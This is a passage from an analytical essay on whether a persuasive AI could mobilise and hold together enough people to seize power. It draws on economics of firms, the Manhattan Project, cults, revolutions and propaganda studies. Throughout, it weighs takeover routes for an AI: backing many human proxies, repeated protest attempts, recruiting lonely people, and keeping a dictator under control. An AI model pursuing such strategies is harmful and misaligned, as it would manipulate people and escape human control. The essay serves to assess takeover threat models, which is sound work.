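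If millions of users confided in an AI assistant, their conversations might reveal more than a survey about how many of them privately dislike their government or their employer. In Kuran's account, rulers and their opponents both lack this information. But a person's threshold, the number of others they wait for before joining in, also depends on who those others are, what the police are doing and the weather.

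The AI may not need such detailed knowledge in a large group. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated Granovetter's model with people who sometimes act before reaching their threshold or hold back after it. These mistakes made crowds easier to predict. When people in groups of 100 near the tipping point followed their thresholds exactly, nearly everyone joined in about a quarter of the groups, while the rest stalled. When people made mistakes about 3% of the time on average, the groups reached full participation within about 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took only about ten rounds, because with more people, someone was likely to fill any gap in the thresholds by acting early.

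Groups of ten remained unpredictable. Macy and Evtushenko conclude that the leader of a small group has to make sure the right people turn up, while the leader of a large one should raise general enthusiasm and be patient. Persuasive AI might be good at raising general enthusiasm. But these are only simulations, in which people could all see what everyone else was doing and became more willing as others joined. The students in the 2016 experiment seem to have done the opposite.

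An AI could also try many times. If each attempt to start a protest has a 10% chance of growing large, ten separate attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one large protest. The AI wouldn't need to know in advance which attempt would succeed. But it couldn't choose where the large protest happened, and the nine or so failures might reveal what it was doing.

Tipping points are therefore most useful to an AI that wants disruption. Rioters all do roughly the same thing, and one night of it may be enough. A construction project needs particular people to do different jobs for years. Thresholds can also work against the project, because people may leave when they see others leaving. Suppose each of the 10,000 builders will stay only while at least 95% of the original group remains. If 2% leave each month for ordinary reasons and nobody replaces them, the group falls below 95%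 in the third month, and everyone else leaves too.

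## What holds organisations and research projects together?

The group of 10,000 builders would be much less fragile if someone paid them and replaced anyone who left. Most groups of that size that last for years have an employer who does this. Economists have long asked what employers add and what money can't buy. Their answers help show how much of an organisation's work depends on people believing in it.

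### Why firms exist

In principle, people could build a facility without an employer. A welder could sell each weld to whoever needed it, and changing prices would draw people towards the most useful work. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) argued that people so often work for firms instead because using a market has costs, such as finding out the going price and negotiating a separate contract for every exchange.

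A job replaces all those contracts with one. The worker accepts a wage and agrees to obey the employer's directions within limits. This is especially useful on a long project, because nobody can write down in advance everything it will require. Coase observed that a man who moves from one department of a firm to another goes because he was ordered to, not because the second department offered more.

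If the two engineers who disagreed about the cooling water worked for the same employer, they would already have agreed to accept the employer's decision on such things, whether or not they thought it was right.

Coase also considered whether firms might exist because people like taking orders, but he thought most people would rather be their own master. If so, employers have to pay for obedience. Enthusiasm for the project is a poor substitute for pay, because an enthusiastic volunteer may have strong views about details such as cooling water and resist instructions they disagree with.

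### When nobody can see the effort

A wage gets people to turn up, but it doesn't always get them to work hard. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The principal, such as an employer, can't fully observe what the agent does and so has trouble getting the agent to act in the principal's interest. An employer may see only the results, which also depend on luck. An employee on fixed pay loses nothing by slacking unnoticed. Pay that depends on results also depends on luck, and most people want extra money for taking that risk.

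A standard model shows how the employer might balance the two. Output is effort plus luck, and an effort of e costs the worker e²/2. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a share b of the output, and the worker responds by choosing an effort equal to b. The best share is

b = 1 / (1 + rσ²)

where r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the luck. With no luck involved, the worker should receive the full value of any extra output. If rσ² is 1, the share falls to half, and if it is 9, the share falls to 10%. Paying by results therefore works worst in jobs where luck matters most.

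Teams have trouble motivating their members even when luck doesn't affect what they produce. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström studied teams whose members share everything they produce and can't see how hard the others work. He proved that no way of dividing the output will get all of them to put in the efficient amount of effort, which is the amount that produces the most value after subtracting the burden of doing the work.

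Suppose a team has n members, its output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e again costs the person making it e²/2. One more unit of effort adds 1 to the output and costs the member e, so the efficient effort is 1. But with equal shares, member i receives

(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n − eᵢ²/2

and gets back only 1/n of whatever he adds. He does best to stop at an effort of 1/n. In a team of 100, everyone works at 1% of the efficient level, and together they produce 1 unit instead of 100. After subtracting the cost of effort, each is left with about 0.01 instead of 0.5. They would all be about 50 times better off if they all worked properly.

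Cleverer ways of sharing output don't solve the problem. If everyone is working efficiently and one member slacks just enough to lower output by £1, he saves effort worth about £1, so deterring him means cutting his pay by at least that much. Since nobody knows who slacked, all 100 members would have to lose about £1 each, or £100 in total, but the team has only £1 less to share out.

In *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on Holmström's article, Border (2004) shows that this argument also covers rules under which pay changes abruptly when output falls. The simplest proof leaves out such rules.

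Real teams of 100 don't work at 1% effort. The model assumes that people care only about their pay and how hard they work, but many also take pride in the job or don't want to let their colleagues down. Even so, the result makes it unwise to rely on a stake alone to motivate everyone in a large project.

### Owners, supervisors and trust

One remedy is to let the team lose money if its output falls short. In Border's example, each member gets a fixed payment if the output reaches a target and nothing otherwise. A team of 100 could have a target of 100 and a payment of 0.9 each. Full effort costs a member 0.5, so he gains 0.4 by working and gets nothing if he slacks.

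The team can't easily run this scheme by itself, because after a near miss its members would have 99 units and a strong incentive to share them. An outside owner can keep the money, and Holmström thought this gave firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members.

But the owner in this example earns 10 if the team succeeds and nearly 100 if it narrowly misses its target, so he would gain by bribing one member to slack off. A member who expects the others to miss the target also has no reason to work, which is the assurance problem again.

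Rasmusen (1987) found a way for a team whose members dislike risk to punish low output while keeping the money inside the team. If output falls short, the team picks one member at random, fines him heavily and divides the fine among the others. This works in theory because the chance of ruin frightens people more than the chance of a windfall attracts them, but it would be hard to recruit people on those terms.

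The more common remedy is to watch people. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that a team can appoint one person to supervise the rest and let that person keep whatever remains after paying them, which gives the supervisor a good reason to watch carefully. This makes sense for loading lorries, where an observer can see who is lifting. It is much less useful for mathematics, because an observer can't tell whether a mathematician looking out of the window is working hard.

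People who expect to work together for a long time can also discipline one another. Suppose all team members go back to 1% effort for good once the output falls short. Someone who slacks then gains for one month and loses in every later month. In this model, whatever the team's size, he does best to keep working if he gives each month at least half the weight of the month before. But the others have to notice the slacking, and in a team of 100, one slacker lowers the output by about 1%, which a rainy week could easily hide.

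Measuring more things doesn't always help, because people work on what the employer measures. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in 1991. A welder who is paid by the metre will weld quickly, and may make welds whose faults don't show for four years. If quality is hard to check, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage, even though the welder then has less reason to hurry.

Much of the remaining work depends on trust. The employer trusts the welder to do the parts nobody checks, and the welder trusts the employer to remember this when choosing a foreman. Trust can cover things that no contract could describe, but it takes time to develop, and some of it disappears whenever an experienced person leaves.

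### The cost of keeping everyone informed

A large project also has to get information to the people who need it. If everyone in a group of n people may have to talk to everyone else, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 people, 4,950 for 100 and almost 50 million for 10,000. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The new people need training, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

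Having managers makes most of these conversations unnecessary. With one manager for every ten people, 10,000 workers need 1,111 managers in four layers, and each manager mainly deals with ten people below and one above. But news from the site has to pass through several people to reach the top. If people leave out a tenth of what matters each of the four times they pass it up, the person at the top receives about two-thirds of it.

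AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) collects experiments on how well groups think. Groups mostly outperformed individuals, but in a study of games like twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs. In another study, Woolley and colleagues (2010) found that a group's performance across different tasks depended more on how well its members could coordinate than on their average intelligence or that of the cleverest member. These were small groups doing short tasks, so the finding may not carry over to a superintelligent manager of thousands.

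Familiarity also seems to help groups detect deception. In one of the experiments, groups that had worked together before were better at it than groups that had just met. This would make things harder for a manipulator who needed an experienced team.

### How science rewards people

Research is especially hard to manage. If a physicist has produced nothing for a year, her supervisor often can't tell whether she has been lazy or unlucky. Luck affects results so much that few people could live on what their discoveries earned.

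Scientists rely heavily on credit for discoveries. The sociologist Robert Merton described in 1957 how fiercely they fight over who discovered something first, and argued that recognition from other scientists is their main professional reward. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David (1994) later explained that rewarding whoever publishes first is a sensible incentive, because a scientist's effort is hard to observe but the order of publication is easy to check.

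Rewarding whoever comes first also gets scientists to share their results, since they have to publish to claim the credit. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) treat this rule mainly as an incentive for disclosure. Stephan and Levin (1996) list three traditional explanations of why scientists do research: love of solving puzzles, the desire to be first, and the desire for money. They report that scholars generally don't consider enjoyment enough to keep scientists doing research.

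A researcher who is second to make a discovery may get very little for years of work. Universities reduce this risk by paying a salary, partly for teaching, that doesn't depend on being first. Funders also ask fellow scientists to judge a proposal and the applicant's record, so anyone who hopes for another grant has a reason to use the current one well. Young researchers accept modest pay partly for a chance at a permanent post.

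These rewards give scientists little reason to repeat somebody else's experiment or spend a year calibrating a detector, although a large project may depend on both. Each person also gets very little credit when many people share it. In 2015, two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint measurement with more than 5,000 authors. Members of such teams still have a good idea of who did what, and they write one another's references.

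### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a good test of how much a huge research project depends on belief. In late 1942, it consisted of little more than discussions and documents. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, uses a formerly secret personnel report to show that employment by the project's contractors peaked at 125,310 people in June 1944.

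Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that the project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. But monthly accounts from the project's official history, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's article, add up to about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945 and $2.19 billion by the end of 1946.

People left the project constantly. Most of them worked at Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium, or at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium.

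| Type of work | Average monthly turnover | Resignations for each dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Construction at Hanford | 20% | 3 |
| Construction at Oak Ridge | 17% | 2 |
| Running the plants at Oak Ridge | 6.6% | 1.3 |

If 10,000 people left at the Hanford rate and nobody replaced them, about 700 would remain after a year and about three after three years. The project kept going by hiring continually. Wellerstein reads the total from a graph as about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, though some people may have been hired more than once. He estimates that it took about 485,000 people to build the bombs by August 1945. An employer with enough money can lose most of its workers and still finish the job, as long as others can do the work.

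Illness was the most common reason for resigning from construction work at Hanford, accounting for 26% of resignations. Another 14% of those who resigned had found a different job, 13% complained about the working conditions and 7% about the living conditions. Only 2% complained about wages, so the pay was probably adequate, although some of those with new jobs may have left for more money.

Besides offering wages, the Manhattan Project had the government's help in finding workers. The Manhattan District, the Army organisation in charge, describes in its own history how the government gave it first claim on labour. The US Employment Service sent applicants to the project before offering them any other job. When ordinary recruitment failed, the government borrowed electricians from their employers for 90 days and made firms doing other urgent war work release machinists and toolmakers.

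A worker who left while the project still needed him could not get the certificate required for another job, which in theory kept him out of work for 60 days. This was a fairly mild form of coercion, and a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford still left every month.

Scientists were in a stronger position because very few people could replace a good nuclear physicist, whereas the project could replace a labourer by recruiting another and buying a train ticket. Many scientists asked for salaries that the Manhattan District thought unjustified, but it paid them because the project could not succeed without them. It also got young scientists' military service postponed and transferred others from the Army.

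Most of the Manhattan Project's workforce didn't know what it was for. When Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be working on at Oak Ridge, the answer was "No, can't tell you. Secret! Secret, secret, secret!", according to Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*. Nuclear Museum's *Phil Gardner's Interview* describes a recruiter who travelled more than 100,000 miles to find workers for Hanford without learning what they would be making.

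The project tried to persuade workers with campaigns that appealed to their patriotism, but secrecy prevented it from telling them why their particular work mattered. Wellerstein reproduces a photograph of a 1944 "Stay on the job" rally at Oak Ridge and remarks that the workers look "a little unimpressed". Better housing, recreation and shopping hours that fitted around shifts probably helped more.

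A sense of purpose seems to have mattered more in some of the scientific work. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, who fed numbers into calculating machines without knowing why. They solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them what the numbers were for, they began working at night, invented better methods, and solved nine problems in three months.

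Other things may also have changed, including the person in charge, and Feynman may have exaggerated. But he reported a ninefold improvement, so the real one could have been much smaller and still been large. Belief in a project may help most when people have to use their own judgement, which is also when supervisors find it hardest to tell whether they are trying.

More than 10,000 people left around September 1945, when the war ended, and the workforce kept shrinking for about a year. The project had lost its main purpose, but construction had also finished and future funding was uncertain, so it is hard to say how many left for each reason.

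### The Super Collider

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, after the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion on it. The Manhattan Project had also cost about $2 billion, but that was far more in real terms, because a dollar bought about eight times as much in 1945. The Super Collider was to be a particle accelerator in an underground ring 87 km around, near Waxahachie, Texas. Physicists hoped to use it to find the Higgs boson, which is associated with how other elementary particles get their mass.

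Unlike most people at Hanford, these physicists knew exactly what they were working on. Most of the project's opponents did not dispute that its results would be worth knowing. *Looking Back* (1993), which the American Institute of Physics published a week after the decisive vote, found few arguments that the science was flawed. Sherwood Boehlert, a leader of the effort to kill the project, told the House of Representatives that it was good science but not "affordable science".

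The Superconducting Super Collider's first trouble was money. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to $11.5 billion in 1993, according to the American Physical Society's history *October 1993*. Congress had to approve the funds every year, and when it gave less than the project needed, the work slowed and became more expensive. AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) records that the House voted 282 to 143 to end the project on October 19, 1993. It was about one-fifth complete, according to Deseret News' *Clinton Reluctantly Kills Super Collider Project* (1993), and Congress redirected $640 million from building it to shutting it down.

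The project was also hard to manage. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) describes clashes between physicists and engineers who came from military projects. At first the laboratory had no proper system for tracking costs and schedules, which the engineers regarded as basic. Managers got one working after 1992, by which time many in Congress thought the project was out of control. Speakers at a meeting reported by APS said that the project's three leaders in Texas rarely spoke to one another and that managers below them changed too often.

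Riordan reports that after 1988, many of the Super Collider's original advocates in the design group returned to permanent posts at universities and national laboratories rather than move to Texas to build it. They included Maury Tigner, the group's director, who might have made the best project manager. Older physicists often regarded the Dallas area as an intellectual backwater and hesitated to move their families there. The advocates were already convinced, so more persuasion about the physics would hardly have helped, but a guaranteed career in Texas might have.

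Some physicists in other fields thought the Super Collider was taking money from their own research, and the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson criticised it openly. APS notes that the cancellation did not lead to more funding for those fields.

The war makes the Manhattan Project an imperfect comparison. Secrecy also hid it from most of Congress, whose leaders agreed to fund it without a public debate. CERN's Large Hadron Collider is a better comparison, because it had much the same scientific purpose and was built in peacetime. Its cost rose too, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, and it suffered major technical failures, but it still found the Higgs boson.

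Riordan credits several differences. CERN already had tunnels, equipment and engineers who had worked together for years, and a single experienced physicist, Lyndon Evans, led the project. More than 20 countries had committed money or materials by the time construction was approved. A council of member states dealt with overruns, so the managers did not have to defend the whole project before a legislature every year. Costs also rose less, which must have helped. But the main advantages were existing trust and more dependable money. There is no sign that CERN's physicists believed in their machine more than the Americans believed in theirs.

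Persuasion might still have saved the Super Collider. If 70 of the 282 representatives who voted against it had switched sides, it would have survived that vote. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, said she was appalled that the government had not explained the benefits better. But supporters would have had to win again the next year, and many opponents had been elected on promises to cut spending. AIP points out that the space station survived despite having many of the same problems, and that it supported far more jobs in more places. Those jobs gave representatives a reason to support the station even if they had little interest in it.

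### OpenAI in November 2023

An AI laboratory depends less on a particular site than an accelerator does, and its staff can move more easily. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Within five days of the dismissal, Altman was returning and most of the board was leaving.

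OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make anyone stay. The employment contract Coase describes lets an employer direct people only while they are willing to remain employees. Microsoft could also supply the computing power the staff would need to continue their work elsewhere, so the board had very little left to offer them.

Loyalty to Altman was only one possible motive. Employees also owned stakes in the company, and OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of these in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. They had good reason to fear that a collapse would stop the sale and greatly reduce the value of their stakes. Each signature made a collapse more likely, which gave the next person more reason to sign. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a board member to dismiss Altman, also signed.

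The revolt is an awkward case for the sceptic, because more than 90% of a large group acted together within a weekend and nobody paid them to sign. But they already knew one another, they all wanted the same simple thing, they could see how many others had signed, and Microsoft was ready to employ them. They never had to carry out the threat, so we don't know how many would have left or whether they would have worked well together at Microsoft.

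### What about Wikipedia and Linux?

Volunteers have written millions of Wikipedia articles and started Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's web servers. Neither project began with wages or a boss who could give orders. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who wrote about such projects in *Coase's Penguin*, saw them as a third way to coordinate work, besides markets and hierarchies, according to WordDisk's *The Nature of the Firm*.

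Volunteer projects such as Wikipedia are a good objection to the idea that large projects always need pay. Volunteering works best when people can divide the job into small pieces that are useful separately. Someone can correct a date on Wikipedia in a minute without waiting for anybody else, and the correction is valuable even if many other articles remain unfinished. Another editor can undo a mistake just as quickly, which makes errors much less serious than in work such as pouring concrete.

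Holmström's theorem also applies less here, because both projects keep a public record of who changed what. A programmer can earn a reputation, and perhaps a job, from good work. Many people contribute because they enjoy it or need the result themselves. A free rider does almost no harm to the others, since a million more people can read an article without making it worse for its author.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, employs hundreds of people and spends well over $100 million a year, mostly from donations. It pays for the servers, engineers and lawyers that keep the site running. But volunteers write and check almost all of the articles, and settle most disputes among themselves through rules they have developed over two decades.

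Linux began in 1991 as Linus Torvalds's hobby, but it has become much more dependent on employers. The Linux Foundation reported in 2017 that developers known to be unpaid made only about 8% of the changes to its core. Companies such as Intel and Red Hat paid most of the other developers because their own products relied on Linux. Torvalds and a group of trusted maintainers decide which changes to accept. The Linux Foundation, which those companies help to fund, pays Torvalds to work on Linux full time.

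## How have leaders and movements turned persuasion into action?

A few leaders have taken control of whole countries after starting with little more than a small party and a talent for talking. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay about AI takeover, cites Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon as examples and argues that if a human could do this, a superintelligence presumably could too.

The AI in the essay works through human proxies, people who want power for themselves, and helps them take over a nation. Since most such people fail, it would back many of them and put more effort into those who make progress. It could also try to unsettle a stable country, or wait. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could fail for years too. The essay predicts that an AI would have quicker routes to power and presents this one as a lower bound.

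A successful proxy would solve much of the problem with the 10,000 builders. Twentieth-century dictators could order their subjects to build whatever the army needed, whether or not the subjects saw the point, so an AI working through a dictator would only have to keep the dictator on its side.

The essay also reports a friend's objection that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, easy profits disappear quickly because so many traders are looking for them. Similarly, ambitious people are always looking for easy ways to power, so few should remain unused. People also notice strange events, grow suspicious and push back, whereas a hacker can break into a computer that was working normally a minute earlier.

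The essay replies that political geniuses have beaten this market in times of crisis. Another reply is that a market is efficient only relative to the people trading in it, and a superintelligence might see opportunities they all missed. The point about society reacting is harder to answer, because once a new method worked, rivals would copy or block it, and some might have AIs of their own.

### How many recruits stay?

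In the 1970s, the Unification Church had a reputation for brainwashing young people. The press called its members Moonies, after their founder, Sun Myung Moon. The sociologist Eileen Barker spent years studying how well its methods worked. Barker (2011) recalls that she insisted on a complete list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

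Unification Church members never left workshop guests alone and paid them many compliments. But only 10% of the people who attended a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later, according to a review of Eileen Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie* in The Spectator (1984). These guests had already shown some interest. Among everyone who visited a centre at least once, fewer than one in 200 were still in the movement after two years, according to Wikipedia's article on the book.

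At these rates, an AI that wanted 10,000 full-time members after two years would need 250,000 workshop guests, or more than two million visitors.

Still, 4% of guests were working full-time two years later for a church that most of their friends thought absurd, and no survey experiment has shown a comparable effect. A persuader five times as effective would keep 20% of them.

About 60% of those who stayed longer than a week left within two years. If they left at a steady rate, that was about 4% a month. Construction workers at Hanford left five times as fast, but the Manhattan Project could replace them by paying anyone able to do the work, while the church had to find another convert.

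The psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied the church's 21-day workshops in *Psychological induction into the large-group* and found that 71% of guests dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out later. An AI might therefore have the most success recruiting lonely people, who can't bring in many friends.

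### Christianity's slow growth

Christianity is the most impressive case of a movement growing without an army or a state, at least for its first three centuries. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% a decade. By 350 there would have been

1,000 × 1.4³¹ ≈ 34 million

This would have been more than half of the Roman Empire's 60 million people. The growth rate is only about 3.4% a year. A congregation of 30 had to gain roughly one member a year, after deaths and departures, so Christianity could have spread this far without any mass conversions.

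Stark thought it spread mostly through friends and relatives. In the early 1960s, he and John Lofland had watched Moon's first missionary in America try lectures and radio announcements with no success, then win over people she had befriended. Stark also cited records from Mormon missionaries. About one in 1,000 of their calls on strangers led to a conversion, compared with about half of their meetings with someone in the home of that person's Mormon friend. Part of this gap must arise because people who agree to such a meeting are already interested.

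Orton (2021) points out in *How Many Christians Were There in the Roman Empire?* that the figures for early Christianity are very uncertain. Stark chose a growth rate to fit later estimates, so the fit is weak evidence that growth was steady. The historian Bart Ehrman thinks the movement grew much faster at first and then slowed, according to Patheos' *How Did Christianity Grow from 20 people to 30 million in 370 years?*. Growth also had causes other than conversion. Stark argued that Christians survived epidemics more often because they nursed one another, and from 312 the emperor Constantine favoured them.

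At Stark's rate, 1,000 followers take about 68 years to become 10,000. If an AI could double its following every year, it would need just over three years. That rate is conceivable because making friends takes people a long time, while an AI can talk to millions of people at once, and some people do become attached to chatbots. But a Roman convert also gained a congregation that would look after him when he was ill, and the AI would have to provide such care or recruit people who could.

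### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had much of what the takeover scenario requires. By 1995 its leader, Shoko Asahara, had around 10,000 followers in Japan, and more than 1,000 of them had given up their homes and property to live in its communes. His followers included scientists, engineers and doctors. The group also had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, including land and buildings.

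In 1990 Asahara tried to win power by running for parliament with 24 followers. All of them lost, and he received fewer than 2,000 votes. By then, members had killed a fellow follower and a lawyer who opposed the group, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. Over the next few years the group tried to develop weapons for an apocalyptic war, after which it expected to rule. In March 1995 its members attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Police raided the group two days later and arrested Asahara in May, when the group was still nowhere near ruling Japan.

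Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of the group for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security. They concluded that the group's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programmes but distorted how members developed and assessed them. In any movement, followers who have handed over their judgement to a leader are badly placed to tell him that his plan isn't working. Aum also imprisoned or killed some people who wanted to leave, so persuasion wasn't the only thing holding the group together.

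Aum is good evidence that devoted, skilled and well-funded people can still fail badly. It is weaker evidence about how a group led by a superintelligence would do, because Asahara was a poor judge of research and a superintelligence wouldn't be.

### Two seizures of power

In January 1917, Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution. The tsar fell less than two months later, and Lenin had no part in it. Strikes and bread riots broke out in the capital, and soldiers refused to keep shooting at the crowds.

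Lenin's party, the Bolsheviks, had perhaps 20,000 members at that point. By the autumn it had a few hundred thousand, after promising peace, land and bread to people who already wanted them. Armed workers and soldiers from the garrison then took the capital for the party. In a national election a few weeks later, the Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote, well behind the Socialist Revolutionaries. They closed the newly elected assembly by force after one sitting. During the civil war that followed, they conscripted millions of men, and more than a million deserted in 1919 alone.

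Hitler won more votes than Lenin did, but never a majority. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2013) traces how his party's vote changed with what Germans could hear on the radio.

| Election | Nazi vote | Politics on the radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 2.6% | Almost none |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | Favoured the government; no Nazi speakers |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | Favoured the government; three Nazi appearances |
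| November 1932 | 33.1% | Favoured the government; no Nazi speakers |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | Favoured the Nazis |

The Nazi Party's speeches won very few votes before the Great Depression. Once the Depression began, the party gained the support of many poor workers and money from rich industrialists who feared higher taxes. Even so, its vote was falling by late 1932, and President Hindenburg had refused to make Hitler chancellor. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, negotiated Hitler's appointment in January 1933. The Nazis then controlled the police, and they arrested Communist leaders before the March election and outlawed every other party by the summer.

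Lenin and Hitler both had powerful backers who were trying to use them, so their cases are a direct test of the proxy argument. The German government let Lenin cross Germany by train in April 1917 because it hoped he would take Russia out of the war, and within a year he did. Papen thought he could control Hitler and reportedly boasted that within two months he would have pushed him into a corner, but by then Hitler could make laws without parliament.

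Germany got what it wanted from Lenin largely because he wanted peace too. An AI could choose its proxies more carefully than Papen did and watch them more closely. But a proxy who commands an army may decide he no longer needs the adviser who helped him get it, so the AI would have to stay useful to him or have some other way to control him.

### What propaganda added

Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Adena and colleagues tested this by comparing districts with strong and weak radio signals. They estimated that pro-government news lowered the Nazi vote by 4.1 percentage points in September 1930. After Hitler became chancellor, he spoke on the radio 16 times in five weeks. Pro-Nazi broadcasts added about 2.9 points to the party's vote in March 1933, roughly a quarter of its gain since November.

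These effects are substantial, especially since the 1933 campaign was aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. But Hitler got control of the radio by becoming chancellor, so that control can't explain how he became chancellor. The 1930 result also supports the efficient-market objection, because the government had noticed the Nazi threat and kept the party off the air. This slowed the Nazis but didn't stop them.

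In places with a long history of anti-Semitism, later broadcasts against Jews led to more deportations, mostly after denunciations by ordinary Germans, and to more hostile letters to a Nazi newspaper. Where anti-Semitism had been weak, the broadcasts reduced both. Adena and colleagues infer that the broadcasts must have changed some people's minds, in one direction or the other. If they had only told listeners that nobody would punish them for attacking Jews, they should not have backfired anywhere.

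In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a genocide against the Tutsi minority, and at least 500,000 people died. A popular radio station called RTLM urged listeners to exterminate the Tutsi. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages with better and worse reception, which varied in a nearly random pattern because hills blocked the signal. He estimated that the station accounted for about 51,000, or 10%, of the 509,000 people later prosecuted for violence.

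The broadcasts had a larger effect on organised militias, accounting for about 22,000 of 77,000 participants. Of these, 16,000 took part because neighbouring villages had reception, and only 6,000 because their own village did. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that the broadcasts persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

This fits what perpetrators said. For *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Scott Straus surveyed 210 of them in prison. About 85% of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part. The other 15% said it had, which isn't far from Yanagizawa-Drott's 10%, but nobody named radio as their main reason. Most said that they joined after an official, a local notable or a group of violent men came to them in person. Prisoners may lie, but blaming radio would have been a convenient excuse, so their answers deserve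 some weight.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, doubts even the 10%. He points out that reception in a village is a poor measure of who listened, because people carried radios to the fields and gathered where the signal was good. He also tested how well Yanagizawa-Drott's model could tell which of two villages had more participants. The model was right 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% of the time without it.

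That warning is fair, but a modest effect might not noticeably improve such predictions. Poor measurement also usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. But Danning cites an analysis of the same data for larger districts that found no significant link between reception and killing. The true share could be well above or below 10%. Either way, most of the recruiting seems to have depended on a government with officials in every community, during a civil war. In one district, killing began the day after the new president visited, nearly two weeks after the genocide started elsewhere.

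### Are people gullible?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks cases like these are typical. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people check what they hear against what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Propaganda and advertising therefore mostly fail when they contradict those beliefs. Demagogues look powerful because they say what a large audience already wants to hear.

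He also argues that people often hold false beliefs without acting on them. In 2016, a rumour spread online that prominent Democrats were abusing children at a pizzeria in Washington. Many people said they believed it. One man went there with a rifle to free the children. Others left bad reviews of the restaurant, though they would probably have done more if they had really thought children were imprisoned there.

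Mercier has good evidence about broadcasts and slogans, but his theory is less reassuring about AI. He thinks people respond well to good arguments, especially in conversation, where they can raise objections and hear replies. Unlike a radio, an AI can reply. People also wouldn't have to be gullible to be misled by an AI that had usually been right, like the politician's AI in the earlier example.

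An AI that didn't mind which cause it served could also follow public opinion, as Mercier says demagogues do. That would help it put a proxy in office, but would be less useful for getting people to build something nobody had asked for.

### The 3.5% rule

A movement may not need to convince most people. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed when at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people.

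Activists began to treat 3.5% as a target. In 2020, Chenoweth published a correction with two exceptions, a 1962 revolt in Brunei involving about 4% of the population and Bahrain's 2011 uprising involving about 6%. In both cases the ruler brought in foreign troops. Chenoweth also stressed that the figure describes past campaigns and isn't a law. Most successful movements never reached it, and those that did had usually spent a long time building organisations and winning over people who stayed at home. Unlike a threshold in Granovetter's model, 3.5% isn't a point at which everyone else joins in.

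Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded. Governments have learned how to divide and outlast them, as the efficient-market objection would lead us to expect. Movements also now rely more on large marches organised online, which are quick to arrange but don't build the capacity for a long strike. An AI that could bring large crowds onto the streets might therefore still be unable to sustain a long strike.

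### The leaders nobody remembers

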